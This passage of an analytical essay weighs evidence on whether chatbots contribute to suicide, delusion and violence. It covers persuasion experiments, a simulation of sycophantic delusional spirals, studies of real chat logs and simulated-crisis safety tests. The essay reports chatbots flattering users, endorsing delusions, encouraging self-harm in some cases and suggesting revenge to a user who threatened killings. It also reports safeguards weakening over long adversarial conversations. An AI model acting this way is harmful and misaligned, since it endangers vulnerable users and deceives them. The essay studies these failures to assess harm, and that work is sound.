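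Google DeepMind has also tested personalization in advice about relationships. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier sessions, another had the results of a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. People felt no closer to the personalized chatbots than to the plain one. After the first day, they were less inclined to take the personalized chatbots' advice, perhaps because the advice felt presumptuous. The rate at which people disclosed personal details grew faster with the version that remembered earlier sessions. Personalization may therefore do less to make a given reply persuasive than to give the chatbot more material to respond to.

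### Facts, objections and rapport

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions 27% more than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Asking about and listening to the person's views before arguing persuaded less than the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

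At that rate, a conversation would need about ten extra claims to account for the three-point advantage of talking over reading. The average conversation contained only 5.6 claims in total. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than the average model, but the number of claims probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time when instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

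People can respond to objections too, so comparing them with AI helps to show whether responsiveness is the main reason conversation persuades. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and still 4.1 points further after the debaters had spent about eight hours studying its methods. When the researchers made the AI's replies as short and slow as a human's, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it lost its advantage over the debaters who had studied its methods.

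The quantity of information can explain why the debaters lost. The ability to respond can't, because the debaters could answer a person's doubts just as the AI could. The test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of quantity, because the slower AI also made people feel less understood. But their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much as their sense of being understood.

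Even a short book contains far more claims than a ten-minute chat, so a chatbot's advantage may come from choosing claims that suit the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that someone who hears more claims is more likely to hear the one they are most open to. A chatbot that has just read that person's objection could get to that claim sooner than an author who has to guess. But their data fit other explanations equally well, for example that people take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

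The test suggested earlier for violent role-play, in which some participants read someone else's conversation, would help separate these explanations. None of these experiments included it, so how much responsiveness itself contributes is still unmeasured.

Rapport seems to persuade people less than information does, at least over a few minutes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarizes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it, but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity. In the debating experiments, human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. In the DeepMind study of manipulation, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while disparaging other groups was associated with more.

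These results come mostly from questions where facts are relevant and people have little at stake. Statistics are little help to a boy deciding whether to confide in his mother, and feeling understood might influence him much more than it would influence someone discussing housing policy.

### Moral judgements and conspiracy theories

It would be more worrying if brief chats could change people's values than their opinions on policy, which are often loosely held. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Each used a 1-to-9 scale to rate the immorality of eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the situation and secretly pushed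 for a stricter or more lenient view. In the other four, the control conversations, it chatted about harmless topics such as whether cats or dogs are better.

When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings in the control conversations barely changed. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people were unaware of the influence, but someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing a case and still like it.

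The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own when people rate something twice. The team checked for this by splitting the control ratings into high and low. Neither group changed during the session, so the immediate effect looks real. But high control ratings fell over the next two weeks too, which makes it harder to say how much of the later change was due to the chatbot. The claim that the effect grew stronger over time has even less support, because the ratings two weeks later did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation.

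People in the control condition talked about cats instead of reading the arguments about the manager. The result therefore shows that talking about the manager changes people's view of the manager more than talking about cats does, but a page of the same arguments might have worked as well.

The same kind of influence can correct mistakes. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4, and Teng and colleagues say this durably reduced their belief. Presenting facts seems to have been important there too. Hackenburg and colleagues report that other experiments have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

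These experiments bear on the argument that a chatbot only reflects what its user brings. If some replies can weaken a false belief and others can strengthen it, then the replies a user gets make a difference. A psychotic delusion may be much more resistant than a conspiracy theory, so facts might not have freed Stein-Erik Soelberg from his delusions. But the experiments make it harder to argue that what a chatbot told him could not have mattered.

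### From a changed opinion to self-harm

Shifting someone's opinion about taxes by seven or ten points is very different from contributing to their death. Even in these experiments, changes in opinion often did not extend to measures closer to action. In the recycling study, chatbot users cared more about the topic than essay readers did but were no more ready to act on it. In Hong Kong, the chatbot changed people's judgments of how immoral an act was but had little consistent effect on how severely they wanted to punish it.

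Chatbots can nonetheless influence what people do when the action is easy. In one of the 2026 experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. There is also some evidence about personal advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which people said they had followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after a 20-minute conversation, and another in which people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. These choices are closer to the decisions in the lawsuits than opinions on tax policy are, but donating part of a small bonus or changing a bedtime doesn't require anyone to overcome the fear of death.

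Most of the experiments also measure whether a chatbot can move people towards a position it has been told to promote, often against their own view. The families in the lawsuits mostly describe a different kind of influence, in which a chatbot went along with existing despair or delusion. The nearest equivalent in the experiments is DeepMind's measure of strengthened belief. The chatbot strengthened beliefs about money more than the cards did, but without instructions to manipulate, it strengthened beliefs about health less than the cards did.

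Averages may hide an effect on a few vulnerable people, as in the laboratory experiments on suicide stories. It is just as possible that a large average shift comes entirely from people who were never at risk. The participants are paid volunteers, and those in Hong Kong had no history of mental disorder.

For the same reason, nobody can combine these results with the research on news reports. Suicides rise by about 13% after media coverage of a celebrity's suicide, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved political opinions 41% more than a fixed message did. It would be meaningless to multiply the two and predict a rise of about 18% for chatbots, because the 41% measures a change in opinions rather than in deaths.

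The obvious experiment would be as unethical as a trial of harmful news stories, because it would randomly assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that encourages despair, a book that does the same, or neither. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the settings they did not test. If an experiment used messages weak enough to be safe and found no effect, it would provide little evidence about stronger messages.

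Researchers could ethically test whether conversation protects people more than text does by extending the trials of articles about surviving a suicidal crisis. One group could read such an article while another discussed the same story with a carefully supervised chatbot. If suicidal thoughts fell further in the second group, that would be evidence that conversation helps people in distress more than an article does. It still wouldn't show that a harmful conversation is more powerful than a harmful book, because helping someone stay alive may be easier or harder than persuading them to die.

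Researchers could study harm without causing it by using changes that companies make for their own reasons. When a company replaces a model or tightens its safeguards on a particular day, users just before and just after the change are likely to be similar but get different replies to similar messages. Comparing how often the two groups later needed emergency care would measure harm more directly than any survey about politics, though it would require linking private conversations to medical records.

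## How harm can build up over long conversations

Most of the persuasion experiments lasted about ten minutes, whereas the lawsuits describe months of use, including hundreds of hours in Stein-Erik Soelberg's case. Over that much use, a chatbot might contribute more to harm than a book because its effects build up, as each reply influences what the user writes next and so what the chatbot writes after that.

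### How the loop works

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues may be laughing at him behind his back, though he isn't sure. The chatbot replies that this must hurt and that he should trust his instincts. The next evening he is more certain, and he mentions a conversation that stopped when he walked in. The chatbot is now responding to his suspicion, its own earlier agreement and a new piece of apparent evidence, so it is more likely to treat the mockery as real. If it also suggests why the conversation stopped, he has something new to brood on.

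Despair can build in the same way. A woman writes that nobody would miss her, the chatbot treats this as a reasonable conclusion, and her next message is bleaker. But this cycle can stop at any step. She may not believe the reply, or the chatbot may instead ask about the sister she mentioned last week.

People do this to each other too. The psychologist Amanda Rose has studied "co-rumination", in which teenage friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. But a friend eventually gets tired or wants to talk about her own problems. Playing a song over and over can also feed a mood, but the lyrics don't get darker with each play.

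The loop is more likely to start if the chatbot is sycophantic, and training on people's ratings can make it sycophantic even if raters prefer agreement only slightly. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate replies 55 times out of 100. The ratings don't record why they chose it, so training rewards agreement along with whatever else they liked. Raters also usually judge a reply soon after reading it. If agreeing with a suspicious man harms him three weeks later, the ratings won't reflect that harm. Companies can train against sycophancy, but only if they check for it.

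### A model of delusional spiralling

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested the loop in a computer simulation of an ideal Bayesian, an imaginary reasoner who changes her beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants under probability theory. If even she can become deluded, carelessness or wishful thinking can't fully explain why people do.

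In the model, the user wonders about a claim that is either true or false, for example that vaccines are safe. It is in fact true, but she starts out thinking the chances are even. Each round has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, at random but in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way.
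3. It reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
4. She updates her belief and the next round begins.

The update follows Bayes' rule:

p(claim | report) ∝ p(report | claim) × p(claim)

At first, the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. She therefore takes a report that vaccines are dangerous to be 1.5 times as likely if they are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each such report multiplies her odds on the false belief by 1.5, and each report that they are safe divides those odds by 1.5.

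If she happens to voice the false belief first and the chatbot agrees, her confidence in it rises from 50% to 60%. She is then more likely to voice it again, and a second agreement raises her confidence to 69%. After five agreements in a row, it reaches 88%. Once she has received 12 more reports supporting the false belief than opposing it, she is over 99% sure, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

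The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, spirals were very rare. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became convinced of the falsehood, and the other half became convinced of the truth for equally bad reasons. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, there were significantly more spirals than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of what the user had said, also misled some users. The sycophantic chatbot misled more, and the difference is the effect of responsiveness.

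Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first, a chatbot that never lies but still chooses which truths to mention, helped but not enough. With two pieces of evidence to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one is misleading, so a truthful but flattering chatbot can usually find something to support a false belief. An impartial chatbot would report misleading evidence only 40% of the time.

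The second remedy was to warn the user, who then kept estimating how sycophantic the chatbot was. This also helped, and very sycophantic chatbots did less damage because she could spot them. But chatbots that were sycophantic in 10% to 50% of their replies still caused more spirals than an impartial one. For users who had been warned, sycophantic chatbots that told the truth were more dangerous than those that lied, probably because their bias was harder to detect.

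The model shows that the loop can work even when the user is perfectly rational, but not how often this happens. Its user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. Real users also hear from doctors, newspapers and perhaps relatives, though they have fewer of these checks if they have withdrawn from other people. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist the loop, but a stubborn person who hardly changes her beliefs would resist it better. The model is also limited to beliefs about a fact, and despair is only partly a belief of that kind.

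It doesn't show that a sycophantic chatbot is worse than a one-sided book, either. A book that gave this trusting user 12 false reports in a row would always convince her, whereas the most sycophantic chatbot convinces only half its users of the falsehood. But someone has to write that book, and it pushes every reader towards the same error. A sycophantic chatbot can push each user towards whichever error they already lean towards, even if nobody intended it to.

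### Chat logs from people who were harmed

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. Many participants came from a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them, and journalists referred others. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. One participant had died by suicide.

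The study describes some conversations that went badly, so it can't show how often that happens. Even within the sample, one person accounts for 31% of the messages.

A language model labelled the messages and found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of those sent by the chatbots. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The model's labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time on a test sample. The loop is most worrying when evidence that could break it becomes part of the delusion. For example, one user brought articles and accounts from people he knew that contradicted his belief in a conscious AI. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded him that he was in danger because he had discovered something.

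Two researchers checked by hand every user message that the language model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help within its next few messages in 56.4% of these cases, and acknowledged the person's pain in 66.2%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Only the language model labelled the replies, so a few mistakes could change that last figure considerably. It is also disturbing that in more than four in ten cases the chatbot neither discouraged self-harm nor referred the person to help.

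The chatbots did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging it in only 16.7% of cases. Moore and colleagues say in their introduction that chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but their results give 17%, which may be a slip because it is so close to the figure for discouragement. One user threatened to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

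Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message in which the user or the AI expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

None of this shows whether the user or the chatbot was leading. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same set of messages to compare two statistical models of how delusional statements spread through a conversation. In one, the user and the chatbot influence each other, while the other leaves out the chatbot's influence on the user. The first model fitted the data far better.

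When a user wrote something delusional, the chatbot became much more likely to do so in its next reply, but this effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted somewhat longer. The biggest influence overall was the chatbot's effect on its own later messages. On average, its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion, while the user's earlier messages raised those odds by about a quarter.

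That is to be expected from a system that continues a text containing its own past replies. It also counts against describing chatbots as mirrors, because a mirror's image doesn't depend on what it reflected earlier. And it suggests that sycophancy is only part of the problem, since a chatbot that had stopped flattering its user might still keep a delusion going by staying consistent with its earlier replies.

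But Mehta and colleagues measured only whether one kind of message helps predict another, which doesn't show that one causes the other. A worsening illness could explain both the chatbot's replies and what the user writes next.

### Tests with simulated users

Researchers have language models play the users to test dangerous conversations without putting anyone at risk. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations in which a simulated person in a suicidal crisis exchanged 20 turns with a chatbot. The six simulated people included a teenage girl and an elderly widow. Half the conversations concerned suicidal thoughts and half explicit plans. Another language model marked harmful behaviour in the replies, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs, discouraging contact with other people or helping with a plan.

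| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five marks for harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The public could use these versions between May and July 2026. How a company builds and instructs its chatbot evidently makes a large difference to how dangerous it is. Unlike books and songs, all of these chatbots are conversational, but some are much more dangerous than others.

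Recognizing a crisis did not guarantee a safe reply. Grok recognized the danger in 85% of conversations but still did badly. Replika and two of the three Character.AI characters gave far more harmful replies when the simulated user moved from thoughts to plans, while GPT-5.5 did better at that stage.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but not the ratings of the conversations. A single OpenAI model rated every conversation, including those with OpenAI's own chatbot. Five marks over 20 turns could mean five mildly dismissive remarks or something much worse.

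An earlier study, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), tested chatbots on 2,160 scenarios based on 18 reported cases of harm, including suicides and killings. A language model rated about 37% of the chatbots' replies as making the situation worse and 53% as making it better. But the researchers wrote the users' messages in advance, following clinical descriptions of how a crisis develops, so the simulated users got worse whatever the chatbot wrote. The test can show which replies look harmful, but not whether they would have made anyone worse.

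Longer conversations also weaken safeguards, at least when the user keeps trying to get around them. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that the share of safe replies from three openly available models fell from at least 85% at the start to between 15% and 44% after about 100 turns. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards so that they stay reliable in long conversations. It has since introduced "safety summaries", which carry earlier warning signs forward, even into a new conversation, so a chatbot's memory can help protect a user as well as deepen a delusion.

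OpenAI's own tests suggest that training can quickly make a large difference. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, an update in autumn 2025 raised the share of acceptable replies about suicide from 77% to 91%, and about psychosis or mania from 27% to 92%. OpenAI has an obvious advantage because it wrote both the test and the update, and outside reports since then have been less favorable. In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). The same week, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's system for warning parents had not worked.

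### Why a count of conversations is not a count of deaths

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was over a million people a week, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

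The figure shows how often ChatGPT has a chance to help or to do harm, but not which it did. The same measure would count nearly every caller to a crisis line, and nobody would conclude that crisis lines cause suicide. Most people who think about suicide don't die by it, and the same person can be counted week after week. The figure also misses anyone who hides what he is planning or describes it in words the software doesn't recognize.

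Even a count of users who died by suicide would not show whether ChatGPT affected the suicide rate. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If 800 million users died at that rate, about 1,400 would die each week even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by just 1%, the difference would be about 700 deaths a year, and no collection of news stories would reveal it.

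Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that counts of reported incidents are misleading because they can rise when journalists pay more attention, when more people use chatbots, or when each use becomes more dangerous. They tried to separate these causes for American users. They estimate that conversations in which someone sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from an estimated 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from 60% to about a third of all such conversations.

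The fall in the share is plausible, but the totals are probably much too high. Mengesha and colleagues based them on how often ChatGPT gave poor replies in OpenAI's tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates in its tests do not represent average use. Mengesha and colleagues also assumed that people use other chatbots much as they use ChatGPT, and they point out that a full account would have to subtract any harm that chatbots prevent.

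### Evidence that chatbots help

Trials have tested chatbots built for therapy, so conclusions about their benefits can be firmer than conclusions about harm drawn from the logs. Moore and colleagues describe a randomized trial of Therabot, a chatbot based on a language model, among American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Those who used it improved significantly more than those on a waiting list. Because people on the waiting list got nothing, some of the benefit may have come from the attention or from expecting to get better.

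A trial of an older chatbot comes closer to comparing an interactive system with a fixed work. In 2017 Kathleen Fitzpatrick and colleagues assigned students either to use Woebot, which relied on replies written by people, or to read an electronic book about depression. After two weeks the Woebot group had fewer symptoms, with an effect size of 0.44, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the evidence. The average Woebot user did better than about two-thirds of the readers. Woebot also prompted its users to come back, which a book can't do, so the result may be due to repeated contact as much as to responsiveness. The trial is still some of the best evidence that a conversation can do more good than a text.

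Neither result shows that chatbots prevent suicide. Depression scores can improve without a change in the number of deaths, and a carefully supervised therapy program is very different from a companion app. The same review cites a study of 29 chatbots on the market, none of which responded adequately to a crisis.

Some users say that a general-purpose or companion chatbot kept them alive. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and about 30 of them (3%) said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* quotes people who credit ChatGPT with saving their lives. One valued being able to talk about being suicidal without anyone calling the police. According to the article, many people don't tell another person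 they are suicidal because they fear being judged or taken to hospital against their will. A chatbot they are willing to talk to could therefore help them when a hotline number would not.

These statements should be judged the same way as the families' allegations, because both are claims about what would have happened without the chatbot. The students know their own minds better than outsiders do, but suicidal thoughts often pass, and someone who was talking to Replika at the time may overestimate its role. Even if Replika did halt the thoughts, that doesn't show it prevented an attempt. Jaswant Singh Chail's account of his surrender at Windsor Castle is stronger evidence than most, because he linked his surrender to a particular message and a judge accepted the link.

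The two kinds of evidence also come from different people. Surveys miss the worst outcomes because they can't reach people who have died. Lawsuits and news reports rarely cover people who felt suicidal, talked to a chatbot and came to no harm. Comparing 30 grateful students with a list of lawsuits therefore can't show whether chatbots save more people than they harm.

### Whether distress leads to chatbot use

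If heavy chatbot users turn out to be lonelier and more suicidal than other people, the chatbots may have made them so, or they may have turned to chatbots because they already felt that way (reverse causation). The students Maples and colleagues surveyed were lonelier than typical students, which fits either explanation.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, was already anxious and sleeping badly in the autumn of 2024. Before she died by suicide, she confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her parents, her therapist or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her distress explains why she had such a conversation, but it doesn't settle whether the conversation made a difference. Without ChatGPT, she might have told one of these people, or she might have told nobody.

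*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, reports the largest experiment on chatbot use over several weeks. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

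On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the study, but they spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. People assigned personal topics were a little lonelier at the end than those who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who spoke to the chatbot did better than those who typed, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

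The finding that attracted the most concern was that people who spent more minutes a day with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it after four weeks, and they saw other people less. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation. But they did not assign how much each person used ChatGPT. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week would probably have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, and no measurement from the first day could correct for that.

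Participants also averaged only about five minutes of use a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. Most were well into adulthood, and the study measured loneliness and dependence rather than suicidal thoughts. It therefore provides little evidence about lonely teenagers who spend hours a day with a chatbot.

Reverse causation and harm can both be real, because distress can lead people to use a chatbot more, which can then add to their distress. To measure the second effect, researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of a group of heavy users to cut down for a month, with other support available, and see whether they feel better than the rest. This would be much safer than asking anyone to use a chatbot more.

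## The user's own choice as an intervening cause

Even if a chatbot makes someone's distress worse, that person still decides what to do about it. Lawyers and philosophers call a later free decision by another person an intervening choice, and some of them hold that it breaks the causal chain between an earlier influence and the harm. If they are right, the person's own choice could mean that neither a chatbot nor a song is causally responsible, however strongly either influenced them.

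### Whether anyone can cause another person's free choice

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe a man who throws a lit cigarette into dry bracken. If a breeze fans the flames and a forest burns down, he caused the fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused the forest fire. *The Puzzle of Inciting Suicide* (Binder and Chiesa, 2018) quotes their statement that a deliberate act is "something through which we do not trace the cause of a later event".

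The later act breaks the causal chain only if it is free and informed. If someone had forced the stranger to pour the petrol, or told him it was water, the chain would run back to that person. Hart and Honoré also held some persuaders responsible, but on a separate basis, because a persuader gives someone a reason to act and doesn't push him as the breeze pushes the flames.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied in "Causing Voluntary Actions" that people cause one another's free choices all the time. A shopkeeper who halves her prices causes a queue, though everyone in it chose to come. Feinberg held that the more predictable someone's response is, the less it breaks the causal chain, even if it is fully voluntary.

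Feinberg's argument about causation is stronger. In the experiment with a bookselling chatbot, far more shoppers chose a sponsored book when the chatbot had instructions to promote it. Every shopper chose freely, but it would be strange to deny that the instructions caused the difference. Hart and Honoré's principle is more convincing as a rule about who should answer for a harm. We usually blame the stranger with the petrol more than the careless smoker, even if the forest burned down only because both of them acted.

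### Giving reasons and giving means

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972) that when someone acts on reasons he got from a speaker, his own judgement that those reasons are good enough supersedes the speaker's contribution. He concluded that a government can't justify restricting speech by pointing to harm that came about merely because the speech led people to think an act "worth performing". Scanlon thought that people who see themselves as autonomous couldn't accept such a restriction, because it would let the state decide which reasons they may consider.

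The principle doesn't protect threats, orders, or speech that gives people the means to do what they already wanted. But reasons and means are hard to separate. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, a set of lecture notes, raises the case of someone who tells a robber that a particular bank has lax security. The tip gives the robber a reason to choose that bank and also helps him rob it. A chatbot that tells a user his plan would work also gives him both a reason to act and help in acting.

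Scanlon writes in *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech* that he came to believe his theory was mistaken in important respects. Godfrey-Smith (2026) has since taken up the autonomy argument again, but notes that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. Even in its original form, the argument mainly limits what governments may forbid, so a speaker may have a right to say something and still deserve blame for saying it.

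The philosopher Jeffrey Howard argues in *Dangerous Speech* (2019) and in later work that the right to free speech has moral limits. In the British Academy's *Should we ban dangerous speech?* he writes that speakers have a moral duty, unless they have a very good reason, to avoid saying things that might lead listeners to hurt innocent people. The listener's free choice doesn't cancel this duty. If a man says he is going to burn down his neighbour's house, it is wrong to hand him matches or cheer him on, even though he will decide for himself whether to start the fire, and anyone who does so shares the blame if he goes ahead.

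Howard's main example involves fixed works. Dylann Roof had read racist websites before he murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015. Howard suggests that, for all we know, the nine would still be alive if Roof had never seen such material. He is right to be cautious, since Roof might have found the same ideas elsewhere. In *Is dangerous speech free speech?*, Howard adds that dangerous speech should not necessarily be a crime.

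His argument applies less neatly to suicide, because the person who makes the choice is also the one who dies. Someone who thinks adults may risk their own lives might conclude that a speaker owes a listener less protection than he owes a stranger the listener might harm, but that is a weak excuse when the listener is in a crisis that may pass.

### The Michelle Carter case

Michelle Carter and Conrad Roy, two teenagers from Massachusetts, met in 2012 and knew each other mostly through text messages and phone calls. Both had been treated for depression. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* (2019), Roy had attempted suicide several times, but each time he had stopped or sought rescue.

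At first Carter tried to keep him alive. In June 2014 she planned to enter hospital for an eating disorder and asked him to come too, so that they could support each other, but he refused. That month she told a friend that he would probably kill himself if she left him.

Around the end of June she went from discouraging his suicide to encouraging it. She helped him plan his death, told him his family would come to accept it, complained whenever he put it off and made him promise to go through with it. She also threatened to get him help, which he had said he didn't want, if he kept delaying.

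On 12 July Roy, then 18, began a suicide attempt in his truck. He and Carter, who was 17, had two unrecorded phone calls that evening, each lasting more than 40 minutes. Two months later Carter texted a friend that Roy had got out of the truck because he was scared, and that she had told him to get back in. Roy died in the truck. Carter didn't call the police or his family, or tell him to get out.

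Judge Lawrence Moniz, who tried the case without a jury, treated the messages and the calls differently. He found Carter's conduct from 30 June to 12 July reckless, but said prosecutors had not proved that it caused Roy's death. Roy had done his own research and made his own preparations. But when he left the truck, he broke what Moniz called the "chain of self-causation". Carter then sent him back, knowing his fears and the danger. Moniz found that this gave her a duty to help him, which she ignored. He convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in June 2017 and later sentenced her to 15 months in jail, of which she served 11 (Newman, 2024, *Speech and Suicide*).

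The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the conviction, holding that Moniz's finding of causation included coercion, "in the sense of overpowering the victim's will". In an earlier ruling that let the case go to trial, the court had said the relationship might have given Carter's last words "more weight than mere words". The weeks of pressure therefore still mattered, because they helped explain why one instruction could have such force.

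The evidence for that instruction is thin, consisting of a text full of self-blame that Carter wrote two months later. The *Michelle Carter Appeal Brief* argued that the text didn't prove she had said it, and that nothing proved Roy would have lived if she had called for help. The court replied that a confession needs only some other evidence that the crime was real, and it pointed to the calls and the earlier messages. Those satisfy the rule, but they don't remove the doubt about what she said. With a chatbot, a complete log would at least show what the chatbot said.

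*Telling People to Kill Themselves*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, doubts that Carter overpowered Roy's will. Roy's messages were lucid, he wasn't psychotic, and the post argues that a person whose will is overpowered has, in effect, no free will left. That standard is too strict, because pressure can make a choice much less free without taking it away altogether. The post also asks why Roy's illness should count when Carter's didn't. This is a fair question about how much she was to blame, but it doesn't affect whether her words made a difference.

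Carter's messages in those two weeks were about as personal and responsive as words can be, but Moniz didn't find that they caused Roy's death. The decisive moment came when Roy stopped and she answered. A chatbot can likewise answer someone's doubts, which a book can't do, so the most important replies in a chat log are those that follow a hesitation. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT asked him not to leave a sign of his plans. If it did, that reply is much closer to what Carter did than most of its mentions of suicide are, although it came before his final attempt and wasn't an order to go ahead.

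### Stopping at the next choice or following the foreseeable results

Binder and Chiesa use the case to contrast two views of causation. On the view they call utilitarian, people are responsible for every foreseeable result that wouldn't have happened without them. On the view they call libertarian, responsibility stops at the next voluntary act.

If causal responsibility depends on foreseeability, Carter caused Roy's death. She also seems to have wanted him to die, so a court could arguably have convicted her of murder. If responsibility stops at the next voluntary act, she committed no homicide, unless Roy's return to the truck wasn't voluntary. Binder and Chiesa see a manslaughter conviction with a 15-month sentence as a compromise. Criminal law has no category for partly causing a death, so a judge who thinks both people contributed has to adjust the charge or the sentence instead. Civil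 courts can often divide the damages.

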